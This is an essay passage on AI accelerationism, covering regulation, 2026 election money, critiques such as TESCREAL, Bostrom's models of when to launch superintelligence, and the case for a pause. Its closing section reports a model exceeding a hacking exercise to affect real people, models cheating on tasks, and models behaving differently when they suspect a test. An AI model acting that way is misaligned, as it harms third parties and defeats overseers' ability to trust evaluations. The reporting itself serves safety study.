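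The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. A ban on training above a fixed amount of computing power depends on a forecast of what such models could do. New York's RAISE Act needs much less foresight. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If regulators know too little, incident reports are an obvious way for them to learn more.

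### Who gains from AI rules

The other argument is about regulatory capture:

1. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. That cost therefore weighs more heavily on small companies. Safety audits at $2 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $20 million, and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion.
3. Large companies know this, and they have the lobbyists and experts to shape the rules.
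4. So AI rules will tend to protect the leading companies from competition, whatever the rules are supposed to do.

eNCA reports that many accelerationists call the safety movement a front for companies that want to crush their rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, used the phrase "regulatory capture" to describe a plan that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in November 2026.

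If the argument is right, the biggest AI companies should be lobbying for regulation. In 2023, they seemed to be. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and The New Atlantis reported complaints that the large laboratories were courting the government to keep competitors out. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says that within fifteen months Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train.

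Anthropic fits the theory better. It endorsed a later Californian law, SB 53, and is the main known funder of Public First, a campaign network that wants stronger AI safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics think the company is promoting policies that would help its own business.

Accelerationists may be right about the motive, but the recent laws are a poor way to crush small rivals. The RAISE Act's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic would have to pay to comply but a start-up with $20 million would not. An accelerationist could answer that legislators may lower the threshold later, or that start-ups will suffer if a large developer stops releasing models they can build on in response. These are real worries, but they concern future rules and side effects.

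Companies can also capture policy by weakening rules. Leading the Future, the largest network on the accelerationist side, wants a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its main donors have large stakes in AI companies. A single standard would spare small firms from following fifty different ones, but NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their AI laws. The effect of a national standard would depend largely on what its rules contain.

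The demand also seems inconsistent with the argument about knowledge and with Verdon's enthusiasm for competing governments, because it would stop the fifty states from trying different rules.

### Accelerationists in Washington

Andreessen used to support Democrats. He turned against the Biden administration over antitrust enforcement, its cryptocurrency policy and a proposed tax on billionaires, and backed Donald Trump in 2024. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He made Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. By June 2025, Metcalf was describing accelerationism as the administration's guiding ideology.

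Congress twice declined to limit state AI laws in 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The White House also pressured individual legislators, urging Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia instead campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won his state Senate race.

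Sacks had left the czar's post by September 2026, but eNCA still counted him and Andreessen among the investors with considerable influence in the White House. That month, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). His tone soon changed, and in October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

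Trump's tone on AI has so far changed much more than his policy. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

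### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| **Main known backers** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to the parent group) |
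| **Spent on races** | $37.6 million in 50 races | At least $23.3 million in 14 races |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, a prominent critic of e/acc. The network raised $80.8 million in total. It spent $8.2 million against Democrats, nearly all of it against one man, and nothing against Republicans. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

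Super PACs have to disclose their donors, but each network has an affiliated non-profit that doesn't. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and such non-profits at more than $180 million. Public First's non-profit had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic, and most of the other donors are unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that this secrecy is a problem when the non-profit passes money to super PACs. It also reports that Anthropic earmarked its gift for purposes other than influencing federal elections.

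Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, in June's Democratic primary for Congress. It spent more than $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it isn't clear what Leading the Future gained from its spending.

Leading the Future also lost a Senate race in November. Its Republican arm and an allied committee for data centres spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In Florida, the Democrat whom Leading the Future backed for a House seat beat the Republican backed by Public First.

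Most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to Sataua's count of the closest races. Republicans did badly generally that night, so these losses are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI. The ballot measures are better evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Chow (2026) thinks this opposition helped Democrats win control of Congress, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. But people can vote against a data centre over its effect on their electricity bills without having any view about superintelligence.

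Political groups can easily inflate their success rates by backing candidates who are already likely to win. At one stage in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had supported had won. The group copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

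It may still have had effects beyond the results. A legislator who saw $8 million go into defeating Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

### The TESCREAL argument

Some critics think the accelerationists and their opponents are much closer than either side admits. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

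Torres regards extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as versions of transhumanism, whose followers hope people will overcome the limits of their bodies and leave Earth. Rationalism, the attempt to make better decisions by reasoning more carefully, strongly influenced effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru trace the values behind all these ideologies, and behind much of the effort to build human-level AI, to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper.

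Torres has argued on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that e/acc builds on these ideologies. Accelerationists and many safety advocates both expect AI to transform civilisation, and both care a great deal about a distant future in space. They disagree about whether the first superintelligence would bring about that future or kill everyone. Torres and Gebru think this shared picture is the problem, partly because it draws attention away from people AI systems harm now.

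This is partly true. Verdon and the longtermists both write about preserving consciousness across the universe, and Andreessen has called himself a "TESCREAList", according to Prospect. But many people in the safety camp came to their views in another way. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spent their careers building neural networks and became worried about what they had built.

The origins of an idea don't show whether it is true. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but his theorem about natural selection is still correct. Similarly, who first worried that a superintelligence might kill everyone has very little bearing on whether it might.

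The complaint that visions of utopia or extinction draw attention away from present problems is harder to dismiss. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an analysis of manifesto-style writing about AI, argues that such visions can narrow the range of policies that governments consider. A government preoccupied with them may neglect a biased system for deciding welfare claims, for example. But legislators can regulate both extreme risks and present harms, and a law requiring developers to report serious incidents might help with either.

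### Philosophy and self-interest

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, White argues that e/acc and effective altruism each put a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. She considers both flexible enough to justify almost anything and convenient for people who are getting very rich. She asks where the billionaires are who adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their own fortune was indefensible, though she grants that some effective altruists live modestly and give a lot away. She thinks Andreessen really wants to return to a time when people admired technology founders and left them alone.

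This fits Andreessen fairly well. He invests in AI companies and has spent $25 million on a campaign against strict AI rules. It fits the origins of e/acc less well, because Verdon hardly began as a spokesman for investors. According to The New Atlantis, he left a job at a large technology company, sold his car, moved in with his parents and borrowed money to buy $100,000 worth of chips. He now has a financial interest through Extropic, a hardware company he founded later.

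White's argument also has the same form as the regulatory capture argument, since both rest on who profits. Accelerationists who dismiss safety rules because Anthropic might gain from them should be equally suspicious of deregulation that benefits Andreessen Horowitz. Asking whether the rules work would be more useful.

Chinasa Okolo's article in Science, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), contrasts accelerationism with "public interest AI", which usually means systems built to meet public needs whether or not they are very profitable, such as a tool that helps nurses in rural clinics diagnose disease. Accelerationists expect unrestricted progress to solve such problems along the way. That may happen where patients or their governments can pay, but elsewhere faster progress at the frontier doesn't by itself give any company a reason to build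 the tool, so somebody has to decide to fund it.

### The defence of optimism

Nadia Asparouhova defends e/acc in The New Atlantis as an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in the tech industry. She begins with the work of Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological revolutions. In the past, inventors championed a new technology and society came to terms with its harms later, but some of AI's inventors started worrying before the harm was clear. Asparouhova thinks the backlash against social media after 2016 had left engineers ashamed of their work. Verdon said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

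She also argues that e/acc is less reckless than it sounds. Its founders repeatedly said they supported alignment work. One of them, Bayeslord, called it "reliability engineering" and objected only to letting fear guide innovation. She describes e/acc as a change of mood with no real agenda, and says its followers want people to make concrete plans for the future instead of vaguely hoping for a better one.

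This convincingly describes why engineers liked e/acc, and it helps explain why so many people who had nothing to do with AI put the label in their profiles. But it is a much weaker defence of the political programme that followed. An engineer can be proud of her work and still have to report accidents, as aircraft designers do. And if inventors are worried earlier than usual, that may be because this technology is more dangerous than usual.

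### Whether e/acc is over

An April 2026 essay declared the movement mostly dead. It placed the peak in the summer of 2024, when start-up founders, venture capitalists and people on the far right were adding "e/acc" to their profiles. By 2026, its author found little mention of e/acc on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. AI had advanced faster than almost anyone had hoped, but it had become ordinary, and believing in it no longer made anyone special once everybody agreed that it mattered. Students who had raved about new models were now dreading the job market.

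A commenter gave a more political explanation, saying that e/acc had tied itself to Trump's movement and got what it asked for, a technology industry free to build. The commenter suggested that a philosophy that wins can fade away, as Dada and Futurism did in art. Andreessen's manifesto includes a reworded passage from the Futurist manifesto of 1909. The commenter also wondered whether e/acc had ever been more than a demand for deregulation, and called Verdon's physics interesting but "too deep for most of his camp followers".

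The ideas seem to have outlasted the label, so the movement is probably better described as absorbed than dead. In early 2025, the investor Songyee Yoon told Marketplace that "you cannot avoid it in Silicon Valley", referring to accelerationism in general. Andreessen Horowitz reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a podcast about the manifesto, on the first day of 2026. That May, CounterPunch (2026) was still attacking accelerationism as the ideology behind a "state-capitalist oligopoly".

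The commenter's claim that e/acc has won looks premature. Leading the Future helped keep Alex Bores out of Congress, but the law he co-wrote still takes effect on 1 January 2027.

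## The argument that delay costs lives

One argument for acceleration needs neither Verdon's thermodynamics nor Andreessen's faith in markets:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age.
2. Advanced AI could help to cure much of what kills them, perhaps including ageing itself.
3. Slowing AI postpones those cures, and people whom they would have saved die in the meantime.
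4. So delay kills.

Andreessen's manifesto contains the angriest version of this argument. Jones quotes its claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die because somebody stopped an AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

Murder normally means killing someone on purpose, and people who want a pause are at most failing to save someone. The same accusation could also be made against AI companies. A company that ran a 1% risk of killing everyone would be responsible, on average, for 82 million deaths, more than the 62 million people who die in a year. Fortune (2023) asked Andreessen about the lives that AI could end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

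Hardly anyone is trying to stop specialised medical AI, and many such programs need too little computing power to come under even the strict limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. But Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, doubts that specialised programs are enough. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because the scanners also depend on industries that did not exist yet, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to do more for health because they could do the work of all those industries. Pause advocates fear these general-purpose systems most, and Barnett agrees that the qualities that make them useful also make them risky.

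### What a year's delay has to achieve

Delay might also save lives, by lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. A simple calculation compares the two effects.

Suppose AI would end all death as soon as it arrived. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and 62 million of them, or 0.76%, would die during a year's delay. The delay would save at least as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.76 percentage points. For example, it would save more people than it lost if it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.5%.

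No technology is likely to end all death at once. If AI would prevent a quarter of deaths, a year's delay would mean 15.5 million more deaths, and the threshold would fall to about 0.19 percentage points.

This calculation leaves out people not yet born. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, extinction would prevent 13 billion births over the next century, bringing the total number of lives lost or prevented to about 21 billion. Counting those people lowers the first threshold from 0.76 to about 0.3 points.

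The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this much further in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that if humanity settled the galaxies around our own, they could support at least 10²³ people at a time, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concluded that, for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by even a ten-millionth of a point.

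### Barnett's case against counting the far future

Barnett thinks calculations like Bostrom's should carry very little weight. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, so he does not believe anyone can predict the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. Nobody would accept a devastating war today on the grounds that it would benefit people in a billion years. He therefore judges AI as he would anything else, by its effects on people alive now and in the near future.

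Barnett also argues that "Astronomical Waste" does not fit AI very well. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but an AI that killed humanity would presumably survive and might build its own civilisation. He thinks this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who would die, but would not destroy the whole future, and he sees no reason to assume that silicon minds would be worth less than ours. Existing lives then count both for and against delay, and he adds that an AI powerful enough to wipe people out could also do a great deal to cure them.

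Barnett thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay would not be if it cut the risk by only one. Both judgements agree with the simple calculation, which requires a cut of at least 0.76 points for one year and 7.6 for ten. He estimates that a decade of delay would lose nearly a billion lives, more than the roughly 620 million people who would die from all causes in that time at the current rate. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it.

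Barnett's scepticism about prediction is reasonable for most policies, but extinction is an unusual case. If everyone dies this century, there will be no human children in the next one, and we can know that without a billion-year forecast. Barnett can reply that AI minds would take their place, but many people care whether humanity in particular continues. The benefits he relies on are also forecasts, since no AI has yet cured ageing.

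### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026) returned to the subject more than twenty years after "Astronomical Waste". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he worked out what follows if only the people alive today matter. He objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who decline to build it will still die. He compares it instead to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her, but without it she faces a small daily risk of death that adds up.

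His simplest model offers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a risk x that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

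A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which it falls. The death rate is m₀ (1 in 40 a year) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

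| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress usually makes it pointless.

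At a risk of 10%, Bostrom's formula implies that a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 2.2 percentage points, a higher threshold than the simple calculation gives. It is higher only because of the death rate he uses. He assumes that people have an average of 40 more years to live and that deaths are spread evenly, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is 0.76%, because most people alive now are fairly young and will die later. With the real rate, the formula's threshold is about 0.6 points, slightly below the simple calculation's.

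The difference greatly changes the waits in the table. With a starting risk of 20% and a 10% yearly fall, the formula gives an optimal wait of eight months. Using today's real death rate instead gives about eleven years, or somewhat less after accounting for people aging during the wait. Bostrom's model therefore seems to considerably overstate the harm of short delays.

Bostrom tests several other assumptions, which can also change the answer drastically. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries that superintelligence might add now count for little. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. If people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives, the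 best wait is 4.4 years.

Even in the cautious versions of the model, the best launch date carries a risk that would horrify most people. With the same aversion to gambling and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's most realistic model separates the time before a superintelligence is ready from any pause between then and its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. It can even be worth speeding up development to reach the period of fastest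 safety research sooner. Bostrom uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for developing the system quickly and then pausing before release.

This plan requires a company to stop just when its system is most valuable, while its competitors catch up. Bostrom himself says that any developer's lead is a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals or governments to cooperate. The plan also works only if a finished superintelligence is safe to study, which many pause advocates doubt.

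### What the patient wants

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a chance at a cure. They recommend that people who want to escape death sign up for brain preservation, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. They think this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence, and it puts nobody else at risk. But nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, so the odds of that working may be poor too.

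Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore move faster. A grandmother may prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, since young people also worry about their parents and grandparents.

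In a model that only adds up years of life, it makes no difference whether people die one at a time and leave descendants or all die together and leave nobody. Most people seem to care about that difference, and many would gladly give up years of their own lives to prevent the second outcome. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently.

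Bostrom leaves the question of future generations to later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His paper is best read as an answer to people who think that any serious risk of extinction settles the matter, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without it. People who want a long pause therefore have a good reason to support research on ageing.

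### Would a pause ever end?

All these calculations assume that a delay ends. If it doesn't, the cures may never come.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy argued that a pause now would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. The essay attributes progress in AI to steady long-run improvement in chips and to growing investment, which matters more in the short run. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so it would be hard to restart. The author thinks that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", so never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

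In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) says an extremely long stop to AI development is unlikely. She argues that forever is a long time and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry about a permanent stop to a man on fire refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She thinks regulating AI too much would do minuscule damage compared with regulating it too little.

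History has examples for both views. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered each time. But construction of nuclear power stations in the United States slowed sharply after the 1970s and has never returned to its old pace. Better chips would make a restart easier than wolajacy suggests. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run becomes about 32 times cheaper over a decade, so it would need much less investment. A treaty that also restricted chip-making would weaken this effect.

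Some people want a pause that could last indefinitely. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause whose supporters hope it would last decades and might "fortify" it to continue indefinitely. Other proposed pauses would end on their own. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company, which would resume training if the others didn't follow.

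Bostrom thinks the kind of pause makes a large difference. If a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, its pause ends once a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. He describes how an international body could make a pause permanent without intending to, by repeatedly putting off a launch, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to jump into cold water a minute later. The people in charge at any given time might also be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

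In his simplest model, even a modest chance that a pause becomes permanent can make launching now the better choice. Suppose that launching now has a 20% risk, and that a pause would lower it to 15% but has a 10% chance of never ending. Launching gives people an average of 1,120 more years and pausing gives them about 1,075, before counting anyone who dies during the pause. If the chance of a permanent pause is only 1%, pausing is better because it gives them nearly 1,180.

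Grace's reply is more convincing about future generations than about people alive now. A sixty-year pause is short compared with the future of humanity, but someone who is fifty today would almost certainly die before it ended.

### How much safety, and how soon the cures

Whether a delay is justified depends first on how much safer it would make AI. By the 0.76-point threshold, someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 0.5% could not justify a year's delay even if it removed the risk entirely, while someone who thinks the risk is 50% could justify it if it lowered the risk to 49%.

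Barnett expects delay to achieve very little. He says aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI models are improving in the same way, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, disagrees in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it, and that a wiser civilisation would probably slow down considerably despite the harm to people alive today. He is less sure that real governments could do this without concentrating power or giving authoritarian states an advantage.

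Both could be partly right. Developers learn a lot about today's failures from the use of today's models, and a pause would deprive them of some of that experience. But as with Verdon's case for competition, the experience only helps with failures that people survive.

The other uncertainty is how quickly AI would save lives. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates soon, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. Even if the benefits start slowly, holding AI back by a year could push every later cure back by a year. Delay would cause fewer deaths if something other than AI limited how soon patients got new treatments. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, for example, but most Africans who needed them waited a decade or more, largely because of price and a shortage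 of clinics. If trials, factories and hospitals hold up new treatments similarly, a year without new frontier models might postpone those treatments by only three months. The threshold would then be about 0.19 points, even if AI could eventually prevent every death.

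## The case for pausing or stopping frontier AI

People who want a halt can accept that delay costs lives. They think superintelligence would put far more lives at risk, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI far more capable than people may come soon.
2. Nobody knows how to align such a system reliably.
3. If it went wrong, people might never get the chance to put it right.
4. Competition keeps any one company from stopping alone.
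5. So governments should halt the work until somebody can do it safely.

The argument can hold even for someone who is uncertain about the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence in the next decade, a 50% chance that its makers would then fail to align it, and a 50% chance that such a failure would kill everyone. The combined risk is 12.5%. If a year's halt removed only a tenth of that risk, it would cut it by 1.25 percentage points, more than the 0.76 points needed to offset the lives lost through delay in the simple calculation. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to think that at least one of the steps is very unlikely, or that a halt would achieve almost nothing.

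### How soon superintelligence might come

The best recent evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staff surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Pause advocates worry that this could feed on itself, with AI helping to build better AI, which then helps even more. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

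The figure of two is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. He may be right, but outsiders currently can't check.

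The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called "AI 2027", changed its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even the member who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be superintelligence or close to it.

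They used several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gives July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty. Extrapolating from what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028, and the group's detailed model gives February 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the methods rely on data from Anthropic.

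The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the two moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied for November. Forecasts that move this much could move back, but anyone planning a treaty that might take years to negotiate has to take 2027 seriously as a possibility.

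Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, has long argued that large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He says they lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan. He could be right about what they lack, but that is less reassuring than it used to be, because these models now seem to be speeding up research on their successors, and that research may supply what is missing.

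Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on other grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. Factories took some forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. A model that does well on a benchmark likewise has to get past hospital procedures, regulators and people's habits. METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, so it is compatible with this view.

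Pause advocates can agree with nearly all of this argument about slow adoption. But slow adoption matters least inside an AI company, where the people who build a model are also the first to use it. And a superintelligence would not have to spread through the whole economy to be dangerous, since one copy in one data centre might be enough.

### Whether anyone can align it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case for the second step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training rewards a model for its behaviour, and many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it produced people who like sex and sugar. For most of history those tastes helped people survive and reproduce, but then people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and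 Soares expect a superintelligence to want things that nobody intended and, like humans, to find ways of getting them that its makers never imagined.

Unlike evolution, though, AI training has developers who watch the model, test it, and retrain it when they dislike the results. How much this helps depends on how reliable the tests are.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It attempted a supply-chain attack, which typically means tampering with software that other people install.

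Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This is hard to explain as simple ignorance of what people wanted.

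Models also increasingly recognise when they are in a test. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of transcripts from the newer Mythos 5.2 scored high for the model treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will act outside tests.

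*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after the researcher added one line telling it that it was in a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

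In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found nearly the opposite at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Models did much better when that explanation was right than when it was wrong.

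Tests may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and developers can't yet tell which in a given case. This supports the claim that nobody can reliably check alignment, though it doesn't show that today's models are secretly hostile. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states more generally that "Alignment is not solved".

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage without solving it. They would give a system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and build in ways to cut it off, as engineers do with other unreliable machines. The British incident partly supports them. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and tested it without its usual cyber safeguards. It no longer gives models internet access by default, a restriction that would have prevented the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such measures work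 only while the people designing them are cleverer than the system. Both sides could be right if they are describing different systems.

### Whether people could recover from a failure

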